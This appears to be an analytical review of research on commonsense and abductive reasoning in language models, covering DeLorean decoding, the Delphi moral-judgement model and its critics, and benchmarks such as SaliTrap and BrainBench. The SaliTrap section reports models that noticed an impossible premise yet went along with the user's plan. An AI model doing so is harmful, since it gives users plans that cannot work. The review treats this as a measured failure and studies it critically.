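L = − Σ log P(zₙ | X, Ỹ, z₁, …, zₙ₋₁)

Here Ỹ is the draft in the form of scores and the zₙ are the words of the ending. Backpropagation then works out how a small change to each score would affect L. Researchers normally use backpropagation to adjust a model's parameters during training. DeLorean leaves the parameters alone and adjusts the draft:

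ỹₙ(back) = ỹₙ(old) − λ ∂L/∂ỹₙ

where λ sets the size of the step. On its own, this would push the draft towards the ending with no regard for grammar. So in the forward pass the model goes through the draft from left to right, computes fresh scores at each position from X and the draft so far, and mixes the two sets:

ỹₙ(new) = γ ỹₙ(forward) + (1 − γ) ỹₙ(back)

Suppose that at one position "laughed" has a score of 3 and "fell" a score of 2. Ray's concern is more probable if the girl fell, so the backward pass might change the scores to 1.5 and 3.5. If the forward pass again gives 3 and 2, and γ is 0.5, the new scores are 2.25 for "laughed" and 2.75 for "fell". "Fell" now has the higher score, and the forward pass uses the new scores to compute the next positions.

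DeLorean repeats both passes several times and turns the scores into a candidate text after each round. For each candidate, BERT estimates how well Z follows X and Y, and how well Y and Z follow X. DeLorean adds the two estimates and keeps the candidate with the highest total. For a story that ends with a totalled car, it generated the explanation that the "car is hit by a car".

### How well it worked

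Crowd workers rated explanations for 100 ART items by how well they fitted the beginning, the ending and both together. Scaled from 0 to 1, the ratings were:

| Method | Beginning | Ending | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.233 | 0.103 | 0.108 |
| GPT-2, best of 20 candidates | 0.474 | 0.238 | 0.236 |
| DeLorean | 0.522 | 0.325 | 0.297 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on ART | 0.510 | 0.375 | 0.314 |
| People | 0.879 | 0.823 | 0.783 |

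DeLorean beat the other methods that used no training examples. But most of the improvement over plain GPT-2 came from letting BERT choose among 20 ordinary attempts, which more than doubled the rating for both. The backward pass added about half as much again. The fine-tuned model's explanations still fitted the ending better. In direct comparisons, workers preferred the fine-tuned model's explanation 36% of the time and DeLorean's 21%, with the rest tied. On BLEU-4, an automatic measure of overlap with human-written explanations, the fine-tuned model scored 3.5, DeLorean 1.4, and people 8.3.

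Qin and colleagues also tried DeLorean on counterfactual story revision, using TimeTravel, a dataset of 29,849 problems. The system gets a five-sentence story with a changed second sentence and must rewrite the last three sentences to fit, altering as little as possible. For this task the loss measures how far the draft differs from the original ending. In one story, Zeke goes to a Halloween party dressed as a skeleton. When the party gets a *Game of Thrones* theme, DeLorean has him dress "like a Stark", after a family in the series.

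On this task, DeLorean did better against trained competitors. The fine-tuned systems mostly left the original endings almost unchanged, and one copied them word for word in 84% of cases. Workers judged DeLorean's ending more coherent with the new condition than that system's in 23% of comparisons and less coherent in 7%, with the rest tied. Plain GPT-2 with selection wrote slightly more coherent endings than DeLorean but strayed further from the original plot. Choi's claim in the essay that DeLorean outperforms some supervised methods rests mainly on this task.

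### Putting both contexts in the prompt

Left-to-right models are "incapable of conditioning on future constraints", as Qin and colleagues put it, only if the text has to appear in story order. If the prompt gives the ending before the beginning and asks for the middle, the model can condition on both. Qin and colleagues did this with GPT-2 in the baselines shown above, and it helped little. The fine-tuned GPT-2 received its input in the same order and made much better use of the ending. The main obstacle was therefore that GPT-2 had not learned to use an ending placed first, which models trained to follow instructions have learned to do.

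COLD, a 2022 decoding method for the same tasks, succeeded DeLorean. *Can Language Models perform Abductive Commonsense Reasoning?* (Kim, 2022) describes both. Current evaluations use neither method. *AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) puts both of ART's observations in the prompt. It did not test DeLorean on a current model, so we can't rule out that the method would still help. But DeLorean needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies do not normally give to users of their closed models, and asking for an explanation takes far less computation than repeated backpropagation.

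### Results for models of 2026

The four larger models that Salimi and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.6-Luna and Gemini-3.8-Flash, scored between 88% and 94% on the choosing task. That is about what humans scored in 2019, although the new test used only 50 items. ART has been public for seven years, so some models may have seen its answers in training. Still, the gap of more than 20 points that Bhagavatula and colleagues reported has closed, and stronger models than those tested were available by late 2026.

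The eight language models, half of them small, averaged 84.5% when choosing an explanation but only 38.2% when writing one. This doesn't show that models have got worse since GPT-2 scored 45%, because the scoring changed. In 2019, people judged whether an explanation accounted for the observations, whereas in 2026 another language model judged whether it matched one reference answer. If the reference answer is that a burglar made Jenny's mess, a model that writes that a raccoon did it may get no credit.

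Another result from the same benchmark supports this reading. In UNcommonsense, a 2024 dataset that Choi co-authored, models have to explain deliberately unlikely outcomes. The same judge accepted 60.7% of the answers, and 78.7% of GPT-5.6-Luna's. Everyday stories are unlikely to be harder to explain than strange ones, so the low score on ART is probably due at least partly to the marking. In a fair test, people would rate the explanations again.

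The recent figures for defeasible inference come from much smaller models. In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tested four open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on telling strengtheners from weakeners. The models scored 81% to 86% as released. They scored 88% to 92% after training on other reasoning tasks, with rewards for correct answers, attention to all the evidence, and reasoning from evidence to explanation. These scores are at or above the human level of 2020. But the test still contains the clues in the workers' wording, and it never requires a model to give up a conclusion of its own.

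In one *AbductionBench* task, models received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six instalments and named the likely culprit after each. This tests defeasible reasoning much more directly than sorting updates does. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the models named the same culprit every time, and most of those answers were wrong. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one. However, identifying hackers takes specialist knowledge, not common sense, and a model that doesn't know the right group can't switch to it. Salimi and colleagues also turned off the models' built-in reasoning for this task, or kept it to a minimum.

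*Wiring the 'Why'* (2026), a survey by an overlapping team, concludes that abductive reasoning in language models "remains at an early stage". Part of its criticism is that the tests are too static and too narrow. This criticism fits the evidence here better than a general verdict on the models would.

### Explaining what happens in a video

Choi's monster example uses a picture, but none of these tests includes images. *Black Swan* (Chinchure, Ravi and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to 1,655 short videos of accidents, pranks and other surprises. It divides each video into a beginning, a surprising event and an aftermath. In the "Detective" task, a model sees the beginning and the aftermath and must work out what happened in between, much as in ART. In the "Reporter" task, it sees the whole video. For some questions, the model chooses among three descriptions, while for others it judges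 whether an earlier guess still holds.

The guesses came from people who watched the same videos in stages. They wrote down what they expected, saw more, and marked which of their guesses still held. Most of the wrong options are therefore conclusions that someone found reasonable and later withdrew.

| Task | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|
| Detective, three options | 65.1% | 90.0% |
| Detective, does the guess hold? | 63.2% | 85.3% |
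| Reporter, three options | 79.3% | 95.3% |
| Reporter, does the guess hold? | 60.1% | 92.0% |

The best models were GPT-4o and, for the second row, Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024. The last row is the most striking because the model has seen the event and only has to check a guess against it. This suggests that much of the difficulty lay in perceiving what happened, not in abduction. A contest on the multiple-choice questions, *The 1st BlackSwan Challenge* (2026), ran until April 2026, but its announcement still cites the old gap of up to 32 points. Without scores for newer models, we can't tell how well a system of late 2026 would explain the chase in Shepard's tunnel.

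## Delphi, the car wash question and whether scale gives common sense

Choi's direct evidence that scale is not enough comes from Delphi, a language model that gives moral judgements on everyday situations. Liwei Jiang, Choi and colleagues introduced it in *Delphi* (2021). In the essay, Choi reports accuracy of 80–92% for Delphi and 52.3% for off-the-shelf GPT-3, and concludes that "massive scale alone" does not give language models human values.

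### Teaching moral judgement by example

Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million judgements. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues assembled it from existing datasets, as they describe in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (2025). About 1.5 million items came from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The rest came from short moral stories, offensive and inoffensive social media posts, and simple ethical scenarios.

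The team used templates to multiply the original human opinions, so the Norm Bank holds fewer than 1.7 million separate ones. For example, they turned the rule above into "it is rude to protect the feelings of others" and paired it with the answer "no, it is kind". They also added situations to bare actions and rewrote statements as questions.

Jiang and colleagues built Delphi from the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, which is about a sixteenth of GPT-3's size. They took a copy that researchers had already trained on a range of commonsense questions and fine-tuned it to produce a judgement from a description, much as COMET produces an inference from an event. Delphi answers with a class (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short phrase. It answers "it's wrong" to "killing a bear", "it's okay" if the purpose is to save a child, and "it's wrong" if the purpose is to please a child.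 It rates throwing a ball as okay, throwing a metal ball as dangerous and throwing a meatball as rude.

### What thirty examples did for GPT-3

For the main test, Jiang and colleagues took 1,000 situations from the Norm Bank that Delphi had not seen in training. Three crowd workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority decided. The 2025 article gives these scores:

| Model | Preparation | Accuracy |
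|---|---|---|
| Delphi | fine-tuned on the Norm Bank | 92.8% |
| GPT-3 | 30 examples in the prompt | 82.8% |
| GPT-4 | no examples | 79.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | no examples | 79.4% |
| GPT-3 | no examples | 60.2% |

Choi's figure of 52.3%, from the original version of the *Delphi* paper, is also for GPT-3 without examples. It is lower than the 66.1% a program would score by always giving the most common class of answer. As in the tests on ATOMIC, an unfamiliar answer format may explain part of the low score. Giving GPT-3 thirty examples closed about 70% of its gap with Delphi, so a fairer comparison would reduce the gap from forty points to ten.

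Delphi's remaining lead is partly due to its having learned the wording of the Norm Bank and the tastes of the people who wrote it. But it also outperformed GPT-3 by 16.1% on 259 situations that the team wrote separately to see how added context changes a judgement.

Other results in the article make the Norm Bank look less important. With 0.1% of it, or roughly 1,700 examples, Delphi reached 86.9% on an automatic version of the test. The other 99.9% added about six points. Delphi also performed better when built on the 11-billion-parameter T5 than on a smaller T5, so scale helped here too.

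Jiang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that AI systems need explicit moral textbooks, citing scores between 60.2% and 79.5% for off-the-shelf models. That range leaves out GPT-3's 82.8%, which is higher than GPT-4's score without examples. Comparing Delphi with GPT-4 given thirty examples in its prompt would be more informative.

### The public demo and its critics

The team put Delphi on a public website in autumn 2021, and visitors soon found bad answers. The Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, recounted the offensive verdicts and the disclaimers the team added afterwards. Delphi's mistakes included its answers to "black people walking towards you at night" and "mass genocide for greater good". The second suggests that a phrase with pleasant associations, such as "greater good", could sway the verdict. Choi acknowledges in the essay that the study exposed "unfiltered bias and harms".

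Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, criticised both the data and the idea behind the project. They pointed out that many of the judgements are not moral ones. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is unwise but wrongs nobody, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which breaks a religious rule. One of Delphi's sample comparisons was between "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" and stabbing someone over one. They noticed that the first phrase can also mean stabbing a person who has a cheeseburger, and it is unclear why that would be more acceptable.

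Talat and colleagues also disputed the claim that the data were diverse. Much of the data came from Reddit, especially a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. In the source datasets that included details about annotators, the annotators were overwhelmingly white and based in the United States.

The 2021 paper presented Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which records what people think is right without endorsing it. Talat and colleagues' main objection is that a system that gives verdicts such as "it's wrong" on any situation a user enters is prescribing. A survey can show that people disagree, but Delphi has to give one verdict, so differing views in the data lead to contradictions in the model. They added that moral views develop through argument and dissent, which an average of existing opinions cannot replace, and that nobody can hold a program to account for its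 judgements.

Jiang and colleagues concede the point about the annotators in their 2025 article. They now describe Delphi as predicting the judgements of US participants, mostly educated and white, and report that it wrongly treats eating with the left hand in India as normal. On the mixture of judgements, they cite moral psychology research that finds no coherent line between moral and conventional norms. That finding may apply to the Mormon's coffee, but not to the soy allergy, which is neither a moral matter nor a convention.

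To support their view of Delphi as descriptive, the Delphi team cites the philosopher John Rawls, who proposed in 1951 to look for patterns in many people's judgements of particular cases. They state that they do not endorse the judgements in the Norm Bank and that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. Choi had already written in the essay that AI should never serve as a moral authority. But the team also used Delphi to pick the most morally positive sentences for computer-written stories, which made its predictions a standard. Talat and colleagues are right about uses like that one. Their objection would be weaker if Delphi's answers took the form "most of the annotators would call this wrong".

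Rawls later held that general principles should correct popular judgements, and the team tried two ways of doing this. First they collected corrected answers to about 78,000 queries from the demo and retrained the model on them. To measure bias, they combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these sentences and the retrained model 0.7%. When the sentences said that people *should* have the right, the rates fell to 0.2% and 0.1%. Some of the answers that seemed prejudiced may therefore have described how the world treats poor people.

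The other attempt brought back some of the logic that Choi's essay had set aside. The program splits a situation into parts and collects Delphi's verdict on each. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", and uses COMET to infer which rules apply. A solver then looks for the largest set of verdicts that do not contradict one another. For "mass genocide for greater good", it discards the favourable verdict on "achieve a greater good" and returns a negative judgement. Accuracy rose by 3.7% on difficult queries from the demo and fell by 2.0% on the Norm Bank. People still had to supply the ten rules, but language models supplied the descriptions the rules apply to, which Choi thought no one could write by hand.

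### Older tests of common sense

GPT-4 scored 19 points more than GPT-3 on the Norm Bank without seeing any examples from it. Scores on general tests of common sense have risen too. One of the best known is HellaSwag, which Choi and colleagues published in 2019. A model reads the start of a description and picks the most sensible ending. The researchers kept wrong endings that fooled the models of the time. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) lists HellaSwag with several other older benchmarks and reports that leading models now come close to human scores on most of them.

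Tang doubts that these scores show real reasoning, because a model might pick the right option by matching patterns. The test of defeasible inference had a similar weakness. Filtering also ties a test's difficulty to the models used as the filter, so an ending that fooled a model in 2019 may not be hard for a later one.

### The car wash question

A much simpler test spread widely online. Someone wants to get their car washed, and the car wash is 50 metres from home. Should they walk or drive?

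The person should drive, because the car has to be at the car wash to be cleaned and walking would leave it at home. Walking would be good advice for almost any other errand of 50 metres. The conclusion is defeasible, since walking would be fine if the car were already there, but nothing in the question suggests that. The need to bring the car would belong in ATOMIC's category for what a person needs to do first.

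The company Opper AI asked 53 models the question, and according to Tang most recommended walking. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) show a typical wrong answer in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*. The model recommends walking, gives several reasons, and makes an exception only if the user has trouble getting around.

Wu and colleagues call this salience bias: a prominent detail such as the distance draws the model into a calculation, and it overlooks an unstated condition. They built a benchmark called SaliTrap with 1,145 items of four kinds:

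- a tool that lacks a necessary property, such as a slotted spoon for carrying water
- a setting where the tool cannot work, such as a lighter 50 metres under the sea
- an impossible order of events or bodily process, such as buying umbrellas today to prevent yesterday's rain
- a lookalike that the rules do not accept, such as a photograph of banknotes offered as payment

Each item surrounds the impossibility with numbers and practical details, so it looks like an ordinary planning problem. To pass, a model must point out the impossibility and not give a plan anyway. In the car wash question, by contrast, one of the two options works, and the user only needs to know which.

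The researchers tested 12 models. These six show the range:

| Model | Avoided the trap | Missed it and did the task | Noticed it but complied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 31.1% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 32.4% | 21.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 27.7% | 49.4% | 22.9% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 28.6% | 44.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 14.4% | 51.8% | 33.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 8.8% | 59.0% | 23.8% |

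These error rates come from SaliTrap, which Wu and colleagues say they designed to expose weaknesses, not to estimate how often such failures occur in ordinary use. While building the benchmark, they gave each draft to a strong model and kept only drafts that it failed. If the model avoided the trap, they had the draft rewritten to hide the trap better.

The table also reports how often a model detected a trap separately from how often it avoided one. GLM-5.1 detected slightly more traps than Claude Opus 4.7, 71% against 68%, but avoided only half as many, and much more often detected the trap and then helped with the impossible task anyway. Much of the difference between these two models is therefore in how readily they contradict the user, which depends on how companies train a model to behave as well as on its knowledge of spoons and lighters.

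Wu and colleagues argue that the models have the relevant knowledge but fail to apply it. When asked about the underlying facts without the original framing, the models could often supply them. Adding a short prompt reminder to check the task's conditions also improved results substantially, without retraining. But the reframing test used cases where a model had noticed the trap and complied anyway, so it is unsurprising that the model knew the facts. The test doesn't show why models missed the trap altogether, which was the more common failure for most of them. The improvement from the reminder is better evidence for those cases, because a reminder can't teach a model facts it never learned.

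### A hundred trick questions

Tang's BrainBench covers a wider range of mistakes with 100 questions in 20 categories. One question is whether to walk or drive a rental car to an agency across the street. Another is whether to google a solution or call the provider when the internet is down.

The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly. GPT-5.4 scored 70.7% and GPT-4o 39.7%. Questions like the one about the rental car were among the hardest, with an average score of 40%. Models also gave different answers to the same question on different attempts. Claude Opus 4.6 was right every time on only 74% of the questions.

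Tang considers the questions trivial for any adult but did not test this formally. Some have debatable answers. In one, a user needs a boat repaired at a dock 100 metres along the shore and asks whether to walk or sail. The official answer is to sail, but a person might sensibly walk over first to ask whether the damaged boat should be moved. Every model failed three of the questions on every attempt, and without human scores it is hard to tell whether the models have blind spots or the questions are bad. Tang also describes ten attempts at each question but counts 300 answers per model, which works out to three attempts per question. The published percentages for single categories fit three as well.

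GPT-5.4 scored 31 points more than GPT-4o, while GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o Mini, scored the same. Among the Claude models, the smallest came within six points of the best. On this test, model size mattered much less than whatever else changed between generations. That gives Choi's claim about scale some support, but size is only one part of scale, and a small recent model may have used a lot of data and computation. Companies also changed how they train models to follow instructions and to reason, so these comparisons can't isolate the effect of scale.

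The scores also don't show that models needed a commonsense textbook. In the car wash question and similar questions, the difficulty often seems to be using a familiar fact at the right moment, which Brachman and Levesque had complained that researchers neglected. Developers have since replaced the tested models with stronger ones, so the best systems of late 2026 may do considerably better.

### Choi on scale since the essay

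In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT's release, Choi told The New York Times (2022) that she was a big fan of GPT-3 but that people made too much of it. She argued that we should judge a model by its average performance, because whoever picks out its best answer is contributing human intelligence. On BrainBench, a model may answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, which shows why this matters. The same standard applies to her own example of COMET and the kindling.

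A year after the essay, Choi gave scale more credit. In *Common Sense*, the abstract of a conference keynote, Choi (2023) wrote that scale "appears to be the winning recipe" on leaderboards, but she still called the largest models brittle and prone to nonsensical errors. Besides commonsense knowledge, she now recommended algorithms that help a model reason while it is answering, and she argued that with such help small academic models could still beat much larger industrial ones. Extended thinking, a commercial method of the same general kind, added only about three points on BrainBench and lowered scores in some categories.

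By November 2026, Choi's argument was largely about who owns AI. She and Carlos Guestrin, both professors at Stanford, founded a company called Noeri that year and set out their view on its website in *The plural of intelligence*. They want many kinds of AI, built and owned by the people who know their own problems best, rather than one superintelligence in the hands of a few, "whose blind spots become the world's blind spots". This argument would hold even if a sufficiently large model had perfect common sense. Noeri's systems are also meant to keep learning from the work they do, which was one of the open problems at the end of Choi's essay.

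Choi now has a commercial interest in the question. She is co-chief executive of Noeri, which sells specialised AI systems to companies and has raised $110 million from investors including Nvidia (Dina, 2026, *Stanford professors' AI lab Noeri launches with $110m, backed by Nvidia*). The company gains if customers believe that smaller, specialised models can replace the largest general ones. Choi traces the idea partly to work with Stanford microbiologists and immunologists who wanted to spend less on OpenAI's models. By her account, a small model beat GPT-5 on their task. But that model had learned to call on other models, so its success does not show that a small model can do the task alone.
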